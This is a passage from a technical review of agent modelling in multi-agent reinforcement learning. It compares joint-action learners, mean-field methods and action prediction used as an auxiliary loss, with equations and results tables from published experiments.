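The loss is 0.36 if the classifier gave the peer's actual action a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if it gave that action a probability of 0.1. For the 70/30 peer in the matching game, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the classifier outputs exactly 0.7 and 0.3, so training pushes the outputs toward the peer's true action frequencies.

A peer chooses its actions based on its own history, which the modelling agent cannot see. For example, a forager whose peer is out of sight can at best predict the peer's average behaviour across all the situations the peer might be in.

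The value network takes *hᵢ* and the peers' actions as input and outputs a value for each of the agent's own actions. Its loss is the squared error

( rᵢ + γ max AV(h′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − Q(hᵢ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) )²

in which AV uses a target network. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest AV given its history.
2. Each agent stores its history, the joint action, its reward and its new history in its own replay buffer.
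3. It samples a random batch from the buffer and computes an update target for each entry. If the episode ended there, the target is just the reward.
4. It adjusts the value network to reduce the squared error, and the classifiers to reduce the cross-entropy on the same batch.
5. At fixed intervals, it copies the value network's weights into the target network.

After training, the classifiers stand in for the peers' actions.

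### Exact sums and samples

The expected action value is a sum over every combination of actions the peers could take. With four peers and six actions each, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, so the agent must run its value network 1,296 times to evaluate one history. A training batch of 128 needs 165,888 runs for the update targets alone. A fifth peer would multiply both run counts by six.

The alternative is to draw *K* joint actions of the peers from the agent models and average the values:

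AV(hᵢ, aᵢ) ≈ (1/K) Σ Q(hᵢ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢᵏ)

With K = 10, the same batch needs 1,280 runs regardless of the number of peers, but sampling adds noise. If a modeller in the matching game draws ten moves from its correct 70/30 model and uses them to judge both of its actions, about 5% of the time it will draw fewer than five As and wrongly prefer B. In another 10% of cases, it will draw exactly five As and the two actions will tie.

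Albrecht and colleagues tested both versions against independent DQN, which is independent Q-learning with neural networks. Two learning agents had 25 steps to collect two items on a 5×5 grid, and collecting each item required both agents. Levels and positions changed in every episode. Each method trained for two million steps with five random seeds. The batch size was 128, the replay buffer held 100,000 transitions and the learning rate was 0.0003.

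Independent DQN did not learn to collect items reliably, while both joint-action learners did. The sampling version with K = 10 learned faster and more reliably than the exact one. Albrecht and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Sampling concentrates on the peer's common actions, for which the value network has had more training, so the value estimates may be more precise. The added noise may also help the agents explore.

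The first explanation is incomplete because sampling, averaged over many draws, gives each of the peer's actions the same weight as the exact sum does. Any advantage must therefore come from how the individual draws vary. Sampling also saved no computation in this test, since with one peer and six actions the exact sum has six terms, fewer than the ten samples. Because the test had only one peer, it doesn't show how either version performs with many peers.

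The textbook's strongest result in favour of prediction is the failure of independent DQN, but it comes from one forced-cooperation task, with five seeds and one baseline. The comparison left out independent PPO, which did very well in StarCraft. Cardei and colleagues' independent Q-learners came close to a perfect return on a different two-agent foraging task, so the failure does not extend to all foraging tasks.

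### Avoiding the full sum

Sampling reduces the number of evaluations, but the value network still has to learn a value for every joint action. Other methods restrict the form of the joint-action values.

Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, split the joint-action value into a term for each agent and a term for each pair of agents:

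Q(s, a) = Σ Qⱼ(aⱼ | s) + Σ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ | s)

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the agent can average each term separately without listing every joint action. It weights a single-agent term by one predicted probability and a pair term by two. For five agents with six actions each, a full table has 7,776 entries per state, while the split version has 390, with 30 for single agents and 360 for the ten pairs. For ten agents, the full table has about 60 million entries and the split version has 1,680.

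Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, GPL, trains one learner to join teams whose members come and go without warning. The teammates followed fixed policies, some hand-written and others trained earlier by reinforcement learning, and the learner saw the full state and everyone's past actions. A recurrent network summarised each teammate's behaviour, and a second network used that summary to predict the teammate's next action. Rahman and colleagues also tested learners that received the predicted probabilities as an extra network input, and learners with no predictions. They trained with teams of up to three and tested with teams of up to five, using eight seeds. The table gives average test returns in foraging, Wolfpack (hunters must surround prey together) and FortAttack (defenders shoot attackers).

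| Learner | Use of predictions | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL with Q-learning | weights on joint-action values | 2.32 | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| Graph network | extra input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Graph network | none | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Plain Q-network | extra input | 1.22 | 14.2 | −3.5 |
| Plain Q-network | none | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |

Adding predictions as an extra input helped the graph network a great deal in Wolfpack, but elsewhere it had little effect or lowered the return. It rarely helped during training, when the teams were smaller. GPL, which uses the predictions as weights, did better in all three games, though in foraging its confidence interval overlaps with that of the plain graph network.

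However, GPL differs from the other learners in two ways, because it has both joint-action values and predictions to weight them with. No learner in the comparison had joint-action values without predictions. Rahman and colleagues credit the joint-action values. In FortAttack, the pair term for a defender shooting an attacker within range had a correlation of 0.85 with GPL's return. They explain that GPL can learn the value of shooting from its teammates' successes, while an ordinary Q-learner has to succeed itself before it learns that shooting is worthwhile.

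The pair terms also have a limitation. If three level-1 foragers must lift a level-3 item together, the reward appears only when all three act, and no sum of pair terms can represent that exactly. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their factorisation can lower returns under some reward functions. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), which develops GPL further, kept the same split into single and pair terms.

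*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for groups of hundreds of agents. It first writes an agent's joint-action value, Q, as the average of its pair values with each neighbour. It then replaces the neighbours' separate actions with their mean, so that Q depends only on the state, the agent's own action and the share of neighbours choosing each action. If two of four neighbours collect, one moves up and one waits, the input is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for those actions and zero for the rest. The size of this input doesn't grow with the number of agents. A Taylor expansion around the mean action justifies the replacement. The first-order errors cancel because the neighbours' deviations from the mean add up to zero, and the remaining error is bounded if the value function is smooth enough. To act, each agent uses the previous step's mean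 action as its estimate of the current one, which is a very simple model of the other agents.

In one test, 100, 500 or 1,000 learning agents each picked a number from 0 to 9, and the group scored best when the numbers added up to about 445. Every method did well with 100 agents, but with 500 and 1,000 only the two mean-field methods learned, while independent Q-learning and three other baselines failed. In battles between two armies of 64 agents trained against copies of themselves, mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning. But independent Q-learning beat the mean-field actor-critic, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the information about neighbours.

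The mean action doesn't show which neighbour took which action. A forager with one strong and one weak neighbour would see the same mean of 0.5 whichever of them was collecting. *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2021) found that the pairwise basis of the approximation could cause significant error in an organisational game. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still starts from the same formulas.

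A more recent remedy, *QSIM* (2026), considers only a few of the joint actions. This method for cooperative teams finds the joint action in which every agent takes its highest-valued action, then considers only the joint actions in which one agent departs from it. For five agents with six actions each, that is 30 candidates out of 7,776. One reason it gives for avoiding the full expectation is that agents seldom visit most joint actions, so the value estimates for those actions are noisy. This fits the first of Albrecht and colleagues' explanations for why sampling did well. But QSIM has no agent model and instead assumes that teammates will nearly always choose greedily, which is reasonable only for teammates trained together.

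### How accurate must the prediction be?

Lowe and colleagues tested what happens when learned predictions replace perfect knowledge of peers' policies. Their algorithm, MADDPG, gives each agent an actor that sees only the agent's own observation and a critic that sees every agent's actions and, in the simplest version, everyone's observations. Their argument for the critic is that once all the actions are known, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy:

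P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ, π₁, …, πₙ) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ)

The critic's update target depends on the actions the peers would take in the next state. The basic algorithm gets these actions from the peers' actual policies. In the variant, each agent instead trains an approximation of each peer's policy on that peer's past actions, using a cross-entropy loss and a small bonus for keeping the predictions uncertain.

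Lowe and colleagues ran the test with ten seeds on one cooperative task, in which both agents were learning. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target but cannot move. A listener can move but doesn't know the target, and has to learn what the speaker's signals mean. With the true policies, the listener reached the target in 84% of episodes. With the inferred policies, the agents matched that rate and did not learn much more slowly.

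The agents succeeded even though the speaker's model of the listener stayed far from the listener's real policy. This may mean that explicit modelling tolerates errors. But if a poor model works as well as a perfect one, the task may not need much of a model. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no condition in which the critic received the joint actions but no estimate of the other agents' next actions.

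MADDPG's prediction problem was also easier than the one the textbook's classifiers solve. Each approximation of another agent's policy received that agent's own observation as input, which is possible in a simulator but rarely afterwards. The predictions affected only the critic's training, so a trained MADDPG actor doesn't use them.

Some recent methods condition the prediction on the agent's own action. The agent model in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) compresses information about the peer into a hidden variable. From the state, that variable and one of the agent's candidate actions, it predicts the probabilities of the peer's responses. Training uses contiguous sequences from the replay buffer so that the model can learn patterns in the peer's strategy. If both agents act simultaneously, the peer cannot react to the agent's current action, so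 including that action helps only if the two agents' actions are correlated for some other reason.

A response model can also be an assumption instead of a prediction. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests agents that compute a distribution over their peers' responses from their own joint-action values, with higher probability on responses that are better for the agent itself. According to the paper, this distribution need not match what the peers do. In the matching game, with values of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise, such an agent would expect the peer to match either action with over 99.99% probability, so it would value A and B equally at about 10, even if the peer plays A 70% of the time. Storing joint-action values is therefore not enough to get the benefit of explicit modelling, because the agent also has to weight them by probabilities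 learned from the peer's behaviour.

### Beliefs over several candidate models

A single model of a peer does not represent how uncertain the agent is about that peer. For example, after one round of rock-paper-scissors in which the peer played rock, fictitious play gives rock a probability of 1. An agent can instead hold a belief, a probability distribution over several candidate models, and update it by Bayes' rule. This shifts weight towards the candidates that gave the observed action a higher probability. The agent then computes expected action values by averaging over the candidates as well as the peers' actions.

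A belief about which policy a peer follows lets an agent judge whether an action is worth taking for what it would reveal. Albrecht and colleagues work through an example in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −5. The agent believes that its peer follows one of two fixed rules, each with probability 0.5. "Coop" always cooperates. "Grim" cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

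As long as the agent cooperates, the two candidates behave identically and it learns nothing. One defection tells them apart:

- If the agent defects at once and the peer is Coop, the agent can go on defecting and earn 0 in total. If the peer is Grim, the agent earns 0 once and then −3 for nine rounds, or −27. The average is −13.5.
- If the agent cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, when Grim can no longer retaliate, it earns −9 against either peer.

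The value of information is −13.5 for opening with defection and −9 for opening with cooperation, so the agent cooperates. These values include the immediate reward, what the agent would learn and how the peer would react. If two agents with these beliefs meet, both cooperate until the last round. An agent that explored at random would eventually defect, and a Grim peer would then stop cooperating for the rest of the episode.

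The result depends on the initial belief. If the agent gives Grim a probability of 0.2, defecting at once is worth 0.2 × −27 = −5.4. Cooperating once and testing the peer in the second round is worth −5.8, so the agent defects at once. The two options are worth the same when the probability of Grim is one third.

Beliefs can also fail in this second case. If both agents start with a probability of 0.2 on Grim, both defect in the first round. Neither Coop nor Grim opens with a defection, so each agent sees an action that had zero probability under all of its candidates. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero and gives no new belief. Less extreme errors are harder to notice. Albrecht and Stone list fast adaptation as a potential strength of the approach, provided the peer's true type or a similar one is among the candidates. They also warn that an agent cannot tell from its beliefs that the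 whole set is wrong, since the probabilities add up to 1 however badly every candidate fits.

One protection is a belief that covers every possible distribution over the peer's actions. In the standard version, a Dirichlet distribution, the agent starts with a count of one for each action. After seeing one rock, its average prediction is 0.5 for rock and 0.25 each for paper and scissors, whereas fictitious play would be certain of rock. This belief gives every finite sequence of actions a nonzero probability, but the agent learns more slowly than one that starts with a short list of candidates that includes the right one. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a Bayesian agent in the prisoner's dilemma weights its rewards by its beliefs over candidate opponent policies, and its prediction of the opponent's move can depend on the move it is about to make.

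## The middle position: action prediction as a training signal

A joint-action learner weights its action values by its predictions of what its peers will do, so poor predictions can lead to poor choices. An independent learner avoids this risk but makes no direct use of its peers' actions, which it can often observe. The middle position trains a network to predict peers' actions, but the agent chooses its own action from the features the network learns rather than from the predictions.

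The main argument for training on action prediction is that it provides feedback when rewards do not. Two foragers that have never lifted the level-2 item together get a reward of 0 for it at every step, which gives a value network almost nothing to learn from. The peer's moves supply a new training label at every step. To predict them, the network has to pick out features such as the distance between the peer and each item, and the value function will probably need the same features later. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace such auxiliary tasks to a 1990 experiment by Suddarth and Kergosien, in which an extra training target, or "hint", removed the local minima (poor solutions in which training gets stuck) from a small neural network.

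### One network, two losses

Most of these methods have the same basic design. An encoder turns the agent's observation, or its history of observations, into a list of numbers *h*, the features. A small network called the prediction head turns *h* into a probability for each of the peer's actions. A second head turns the same *h* into action values or into the agent's own policy. Training minimises a combined loss:

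L = L_RL + λ L_pred

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, such as the squared error in Q-learning. L_pred is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the action the peer took, and λ sets the weight of L_pred.

Each head learns only from its own loss. The encoder learns from both, because both heads depend on *h*:

∂L/∂h = ∂L_RL/∂h + λ ∂L_pred/∂h

With λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary implicit modeller. As λ grows, the prediction loss has more influence on the encoder. Some methods stop the first term's gradient from reaching the encoder, so that only the prediction loss shapes the features the policy uses. In all these versions the agent can discard the prediction head after training, because no decision depends on its output. This distinguishes the design from the stand-alone classifiers of joint-action learning and from Petran and Edelkamp's foraging agent, whose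 Q-network takes the predicted map as input.

The matching game shows why a wrong prediction does less harm here. Suppose the agent meets two peers, one that plays A 70% of the time and one that plays A 30% of the time. A biased classifier estimates these probabilities as 0.45 and 0.10. As in the earlier example, the first error makes a joint-action learner play B and earn 3 a round instead of 7. Now suppose a value head receives the same estimates as a feature *h*. It learns from rewards, which average 7 for A when *h* is 0.45 and 3 when *h* is 0.10. A single linear layer can fit both with Q(A) ≈ 1.9 + 11.4*h*, and the agent plays A against the first peer and B against the second. The feature only has to differ between the peers. If it were 0.5 for both, the value head would have to rely on its other features, as an implicit modeller does.

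Action prediction can still hurt performance because the two losses compete for the same features. With a large λ, the encoder may use its capacity on details of the peer's behaviour that do not affect reward. Unlike an agent with a separate model of its peer, this agent also cannot immediately compute new action values when the rewards change.

Two earlier findings fit the idea that a prediction works better as a training loss than as an input. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite a 2017 study of single-agent navigation in which training a network to predict depth worked better than giving it the depth as an input. Rahman and colleagues found that their networks seldom gained from predictions as an extra input.

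### Does it help to supervise the features?

The Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON), published by He and colleagues in 2016, was the first deep-learning version of the idea. One part of the network turns the game state into features *hˢ*, and the extra branch described earlier turns the record of the opponent's play into features *hᵒ*. He and colleagues combined the two sets of features in different ways.

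The concatenation version joins *hˢ* and *hᵒ* into one list, from which the last layers compute the Q values. The mixture-of-experts version contains several expert networks, each of which computes its own Q values from the state features alone. A gating network turns *hᵒ* into weights that add up to 1, and the final value is the weighted average:

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ(hᵒ) Qᵢ(hˢ, a)

This resembles the expected action value, with the weights in place of the probabilities of the opponent's actions, but no expert has to correspond to a particular action. The network learns its own way to divide up opponents from reward alone.

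He and colleagues trained both versions with and without an extra output that predicted either the opponent's action or its general type. The opponents in both games, soccer and quiz bowl, were not learning. The soccer opponent was the two-mode script described earlier. In quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players buzz in before the question ends, the opponents were logged buzzes from 3,610 human players. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. A separate network guessed the answer, and the agent learned only when to buzz. Its record of each opponent held the number of questions answered, the average buzz position and the error rate.

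The table gives mean rewards, for soccer over the last ten rounds of training and for quiz bowl on held-out questions.

| Network | Extra training target | Soccer | Quiz bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | none | 0.616 | 0.95 |
| Concatenation | none | 0.660 | 1.04 |
| Concatenation | opponent's action | 0.672 | 1.34 |
| Concatenation | opponent's type | 0.669 | 1.25 |
| Mixture of experts | none | 0.675 | 1.29 |
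| Mixture of experts | opponent's action | 0.664 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of experts | opponent's type | 0.672 | 1.29 |

Every version of DRON beat plain DQN, so the record of the opponent was useful. Action supervision helped the concatenation network and hurt the mixture-of-experts network in both games. He and colleagues suggest that the concatenation network needs the sharper description of the opponent that supervision provides, because it has only one set of Q values. The experts already sort opponents by how they change the Q values, and sorting them by next action may produce different groups. In quiz bowl, supervision by opponent type worked best with four experts, which was also the number of types.

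The soccer differences are too small to be strong evidence. The networks trained against a single mode averaged 0.70 across the two modes, so the unsupervised mixture was already close to the best score any agent could expect. Quiz bowl left more room for improvement. Plain DQN played as if every opponent were typical and lost an average of 1.01 points a question to the players who buzzed latest, while the two unsupervised DRON networks gained 0.81 and 0.56 against them. Action supervision also had a much larger effect in quiz bowl, +0.30 for one network and −0.29 for the other. He and colleagues concluded that the gain from explicit modelling was limited, though they expected it to matter more in games with hidden information, where it is clear what an agent needs to predict.

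### Features trained to infer a policy

DRON depended on hand-designed features for each game. *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (Hong, Su et al., 2018) replaced them with features learned from images. Its network, DPIQN, reads the last 12 frames of a soccer game. After shared image-processing layers, it splits into two branches. One produces ordinary features *h^Q*, and the other produces "policy features" *h^PI*, from which a prediction head infers the peer's next action. The network multiplies *h^Q* and *h^PI* element by element and computes its Q values from the product. It uses the inferred action probabilities only in the prediction loss.

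In the combined loss, the weight sits on the Q-learning term and changes during training:

L = λ L^Q + L^PI, with λ = 1/√L^PI

At first the prediction head can only guess among the peer's five actions, so L^PI is about ln 5 = 1.61 and λ is 0.79. If L^PI falls to 0.04, λ rises to 5, so training focuses mostly on predicting the peer's actions early on and on learning Q values later. A recurrent version, DRPIQN, reads one frame at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

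With one player on each side, the opponent again followed a script with an attacking and a defending mode. After 2 million steps, Hong and colleagues tested each agent over 100,000 games, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Plain DQN averaged −0.063 and a recurrent DQN 0.028, while DPIQN and DRPIQN both averaged 0.999. A DQN trained only against the defending script averaged 0.959 against it but lost every game to the attacking one. When the opponent switched modes every 4 to 10 steps, which it had never done in training, DPIQN still averaged 0.909 and DRPIQN 0.947.

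In a two-against-two version with three scripted peers, the choice of whom to model changed the results in ways that are hard to explain. DPIQN averaged 0.761 when it modelled all three, 0.645 when it modelled only the opponents and 0.233 when it modelled only its teammate. DRPIQN showed the reverse order, averaging 0.695, 0.714 and 0.854 respectively. Hong and colleagues concluded from the high scores that modelling only some of the peers can be enough. They don't report the spread across training runs, so part of the pattern may be chance.

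In another test, the teammate was an ordinary DQN that was also learning, and the two opponents were scripted. DPIQN modelled only the teammate, and its team averaged 0.829. With a second DQN in place of DPIQN, the team averaged 0.529. A DQN that also received the training epoch and exploration rate as inputs, an earlier remedy for non-stationarity, reached 0.555. The DPIQN agent scored the goal itself in 31.5% of games and otherwise tended to run forward in support. Its team drew 12% of games, compared with 40% for the DQN pair.

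These scores are strong evidence for the network but weaker evidence for the prediction loss. Hong and colleagues also trained two reduced versions of DPIQN against one opponent, one without the adaptive weight and one without the prediction loss. Both reached the same training reward as the full version, about 0.8, but the full version got there much faster and with a steadier Q-learning loss. Plain DQN never came close to that reward, so most of the final gap between DQN and DPIQN probably came from the network's second branch and multiplication, while the prediction loss sped up training.

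Hernandez-Leal and colleagues asked how much of the network the two tasks should share. They built on A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and learn from fresh experience, without a replay buffer. Their parameter-sharing design shares all layers except the last between the two tasks and adds a prediction head beside the actor and the critic. Their policy-feature design follows DPIQN: it splits the later layers in two and multiplies the peer's features into those the actor and critic use. They halved the width of the split layers to keep the two networks the same size.

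The first task was to carry an object to a goal with a scripted partner. Both agents had to hold the object and choose the same direction, and the reward came only on delivery. One partner was "hesitant" and moved partly at random, and the other was "stubborn" and insisted on certain paths. For the first 30,000 episodes all three agents did about equally well. Plain A3C then became unstable with the hesitant partner and its reward fell. Over ten runs, the parameter-sharing agent did significantly better from episode 60,000 with the hesitant partner and from episode 90,000 with the stubborn one.

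The second task was two-player Pommerman, a game of placing bombs in a maze, against the game's built-in scripted opponent. Both designs outperformed A3C over five runs. Parameter sharing was significantly better than A3C after 3.5 million of the 6 million episodes, and policy features after 5.5 million. Agents trained with these designs learned to block the opponent's path so that its own bombs killed it, which plain A3C agents never learned.

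So the simpler design did at least as well as the more elaborate one. The weight λ mattered little with the hesitant partner. With the stubborn partner, the best settings were a small constant weight of 0.1 or a weight that shrank quickly, perhaps because such a regular partner is easy to learn. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues left the study of peers that learn for future work.

*BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) used the prediction head for two purposes. Its agent played Connect4 against fixed opponents and chose its training moves by tree search, which simulates possible continuations. The head shaped the network's features, as in DPIQN, and the search used its predictions to choose which of the opponent's replies to examine first. Simulated results could later override these predictions, so a poor prediction wasted search time but did not determine the move. With the same computing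 time, the agent learned to play significantly better than one without opponent models.

### Peers' data as a training target only

In all the designs so far, the agent observes its peers' actions, at least as training labels, and most were tested where the agent could see the whole board. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) addresses agents that see little of their peers after training. Its method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses peers' observations and actions as training targets but never as inputs.

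At each step a recurrent encoder reads the agent's own observations and past actions and produces an embedding *zₜ*, a short list of numbers. A decoder tries to reconstruct from *zₜ* what the peer saw, *oₜ*, and what it did, *aₜ*. The loss over an episode of *T* steps is

L = (1/T) Σ [ (f_o(zₜ) − oₜ)² − log f_π(aₜ | zₜ) ]

The first term is the squared error on the peer's observation, and the second is the cross-entropy on its action. The policy, trained with A2C, receives the agent's own observation and *zₜ*. Papoudakis and colleagues blocked the policy's gradient from reaching the encoder, so the encoder learns only from reconstructing the peer, not from reward. They discarded the decoder after training.

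The LIAM experiments used three partially observable games, each with ten fixed peer policies, one of which was drawn at random for each episode. In the first game, two agents each had to reach a landmark of their own colour but could see only the other's colour, so each had to signal to the other. The second was level-based foraging on a 20×20 grid, where the agent could see four cells in each direction. In the third, the agent was prey that earned a reward when exactly one of three predators caught it and lost one when more than one did.

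The two most relevant baselines for LIAM serve as an upper and a lower reference point. The upper baseline had the same design as LIAM but could read the peer's actual observations and actions while playing. The lower baseline was a recurrent A2C agent with no agent model, which had to recognise peers implicitly from its own history. In all three games, LIAM's returns, averaged over five seeds, were closer to the upper baseline's than to the lower one's. A classifier trained to identify which of the ten policies the peer was following came close to LIAM only in the colour game, where the policies used plainly different signals.

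The colour game shows how the embedding works. The agent's own colour is part of the peer's observation, so a decoder that reconstructs that observation must infer the colour. In one episode that Papoudakis and colleagues traced, the agent was red. The decoder started with roughly equal values for all three colours, gave blue the highest value by step 7, and settled on red after the agent had sent more signals and observed the peer's responses. Over many episodes, it identified both the colour and the peer's action with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps.

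Ablations in the same game removed parts of LIAM's design one at a time. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the peer's actions or only the peer's observations. They were lowest when the decoder predicted the agent's own next observation and action and used no data from the peer. So the gain came from the peer's data rather than from having an extra task, at least in a game where that data includes a fact the agent needs and cannot see. LIAM also needs the peer's actions to affect what the agent observes. Otherwise the encoder can only learn an average over all the peers it might be facing.

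Albrecht and colleagues ran a related test in which both agents were learning. The two agents had 25 steps to collect two items on an 8×8 foraging grid, and collecting each item required both of them. Both were trained with A2C and a centralised critic. In one condition, each agent also had an encoder that embedded its own history and a decoder that used the embedding to predict the other agent's action probabilities. The policy and the critic both received the embedding. These agents learned faster, reached higher average returns and varied less across five seeds than agents without the encoder and decoder.

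The agents could see the whole grid, so they were not recovering hidden facts about the board. But the peer's policy kept changing, and an embedding that tracks those changes could still be useful. The experiment has no condition that adds the encoder without its prediction loss, so it cannot separate the effect of prediction from that of a larger network. DPIQN's ablation suggests that this distinction matters.

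### Is the next action the right target?

LIAM did worse when it predicted only actions. Other researchers have argued more generally that a peer's next move is a poor prediction target. In foraging, one step to the left reveals little, while the item the peer is walking towards determines where it will be for the next ten steps.

OMG, a 2024 method by Xiaopeng Yu, Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu, infers the other agent's subgoal. According to *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), OMG trains an embedding to represent a future state of the environment, on the grounds that predicting only the next action is short-sighted. The training targets come from a network pretrained to compress states.

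The 2026 study argues that no single prediction target suits every game, because the next action is all that matters in rock-paper-scissors, while the position several moves ahead matters more in chess. Its method, MIX, trains four recurrent encoders, one each to predict the peers' next actions, the peers' current observations, a future state, and the agent's own future reward. As in LIAM, only the prediction losses train the encoders. A gating layer, which learns from the policy's reward, weights and sums the four embeddings.

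The reward target is the new part. The encoder does not output a number for the coming reward. Instead, for each moment in a batch of experience, training scores the embedding against the reward totals that followed every moment in the batch, and rewards a high score for the right one:

L = − log [ exp(sim(zₜ, Rₜ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zₜ, Rⱼ)/τ) ]

Here *Rₜ* is the sum of the agent's rewards over the next few steps (2 to 10, depending on the game), "sim" measures how well an embedding matches a reward total, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. If four candidates match equally well, the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and it approaches 0 as the correct one scores further above the others. A simpler squared-error loss on the same target did noticeably worse in a predator-prey test.

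A short proof supports the choice. Let *G* be the agent's full return, *o* its observation and *z* the embedding, and write H for uncertainty (entropy) and I for the information that one quantity carries about another. Then

H(G | o, z) ≤ H(r₁, …, r_k) − I(z; r₁, …, r_k) + C

where *r₁* to *r_k* are the next *k* rewards and C covers the rewards after that. The more the embedding reveals about the next *k* rewards, the lower the ceiling on the uncertainty about the return. The proof does not mention peers, though, and an embedding could satisfy it by tracking the agent's own position. The target is also close to what any critic already estimates, so this version of the middle position comes near to implicit modelling. The study checked whether the embedding nevertheless described the peers. A simple linear classifier could identify which peer the agent was facing from the embedding, well above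 chance and better than from an untrained encoder.

The tests covered a small poker game, predator-prey with a limited view, foraging, and football against six built-in players. The peers followed hand-written rules, the game's own AI, or policies trained beforehand, and none of them learned while the agent trained. Each of the four targets, used alone, did badly in at least one game. Predicting future reward worked best in predator-prey and foraging but was weak in poker, where predicting the peer's observations worked best because those observations include the peer's hidden card. Predicting the next action did poorly in general but was competitive in football. MIX matched or beat the best single target in every game except poker, where it was slightly behind.

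OMG matched MIX in foraging when the peers had little variety, but in one predator-prey condition it scored lower than an agent that did not model its peers. The study attributes this to the difficulty of reconstructing future states from a limited view. Both the score and the explanation deserve some caution because the designers of a competing method ran the test and adapted OMG to partial observability themselves.

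The study tested the basic design directly by adding the four prediction losses to PPO as extra heads, with no gating or separate encoders. In predator-prey with a limited view, this agent beat plain PPO. When the prey could see every predator, it lost this advantage, while MIX still beat plain PPO. The study attributes this to interference, because in a shared network the four losses and the policy loss pull the same weights in different directions, while separate encoders keep them apart. A single recurrent encoder with as many parameters as MIX's four combined, trained on all four losses, behaved like the extra heads. This conflicts with Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' account, in which auxiliary tasks work by sharing features. Their 2019 agents may have suffered less because they had only one prediction task.

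### Training agents to be predictable

If prediction is hard, a team can make it easier from the other side. Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents both to predict their teammates and to act as their teammates predicted. They started from Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG. Each actor received extra heads that predicted the teammates' actions from its own observation. If *Jᵢⱼ* is agent *i*'s accuracy in predicting agent *j* (the negative of its squared error), then agent *i* maximises

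J = J_return + λ₁ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ + λ₂ Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ

The λ₁ term is the familiar auxiliary task. The λ₂ term is new, and its gradient flows into agent *i*'s own actions and moves them towards what the other agents expected. Setting λ₂ to zero leaves only agent modelling, so the experiment separates the two effects. All the teammates were learning at the same time. The table shows mean return with its standard error over ten seeds.

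| Task | MADDPG | With prediction | With prediction and predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (three agents cover three landmarks) | 159 ± 6 | 183 ± 10 | 216 ± 12 |
| Bounce (two linked agents deflect a ball) | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 5.8 ± 1.3 |
| Chase (two agents corner scripted prey) | 834 ± 80 | 946 ± 69 | 917 ± 90 |
| Compromise (two linked agents, each with its own landmark) | 18.1 ± 1.1 | 12.9 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 0.9 |

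Prediction alone clearly helped only in Spread, where predictability added more. In Bounce only the two together helped, and the errors are large. In Chase all the methods did about equally well. Compromise is the only task in which the agents' interests conflict, because the agents are linked and one's progress can pull the other away from its landmark. There prediction lowered the return and predictability halved it. Roy and colleagues therefore regard the method as suited to purely cooperative tasks. Their other method, which had the agents switch between a few behaviours in step and did not predict actions, reached 31.1 in Compromise and was the best of their methods overall.

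They also tracked the prediction error during training in Spread. It was lowest with both terms active, but rose again after about 8,000 episodes, when the agents began to master the task and the return began to outweigh the extra terms. This fits the idea that the prediction loss matters most while rewards are scarce. The prediction loss was not enough in a harder task, a Google Research Football drill against scripted defenders, where MADDPG averaged 0.004 and the predictable agents 0.006, so neither learned to score reliably. Roy and colleagues also warn that if deployed agents rely on their teammates' behaviour, an attacker who takes control of one teammate can influence the rest.

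## Does a prediction tell the agent anything its value function does not?

In an early experiment on this question, Claus and Boutilier (1998, *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*) had two agents play the matching game for 50 rounds. Both agents were independent Q-learners in some trials and joint-action learners in others, so each agent's partner was also learning.

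All the agents used Boltzmann exploration, which turns values into probabilities of acting:

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(a′)/T)

The temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. An agent that values A at 7 and B at 3 plays A 56% of the time at T = 16 and 98% of the time at T = 1. Claus and Boutilier lowered *T* over the rounds, and the joint-action learners used their expected action values in place of Q(a).

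On average over 100 trials, pairs of independent learners and pairs of joint-action learners both learned to match quickly. The joint-action learners were only slightly more likely to match after the same number of rounds, even though they had seen every move their peer made. Claus and Boutilier's explanation is that an agent has to reduce its joint-action values to one number per action before it can choose, and that number is roughly the one an independent learner already has.

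### Two routes to one average

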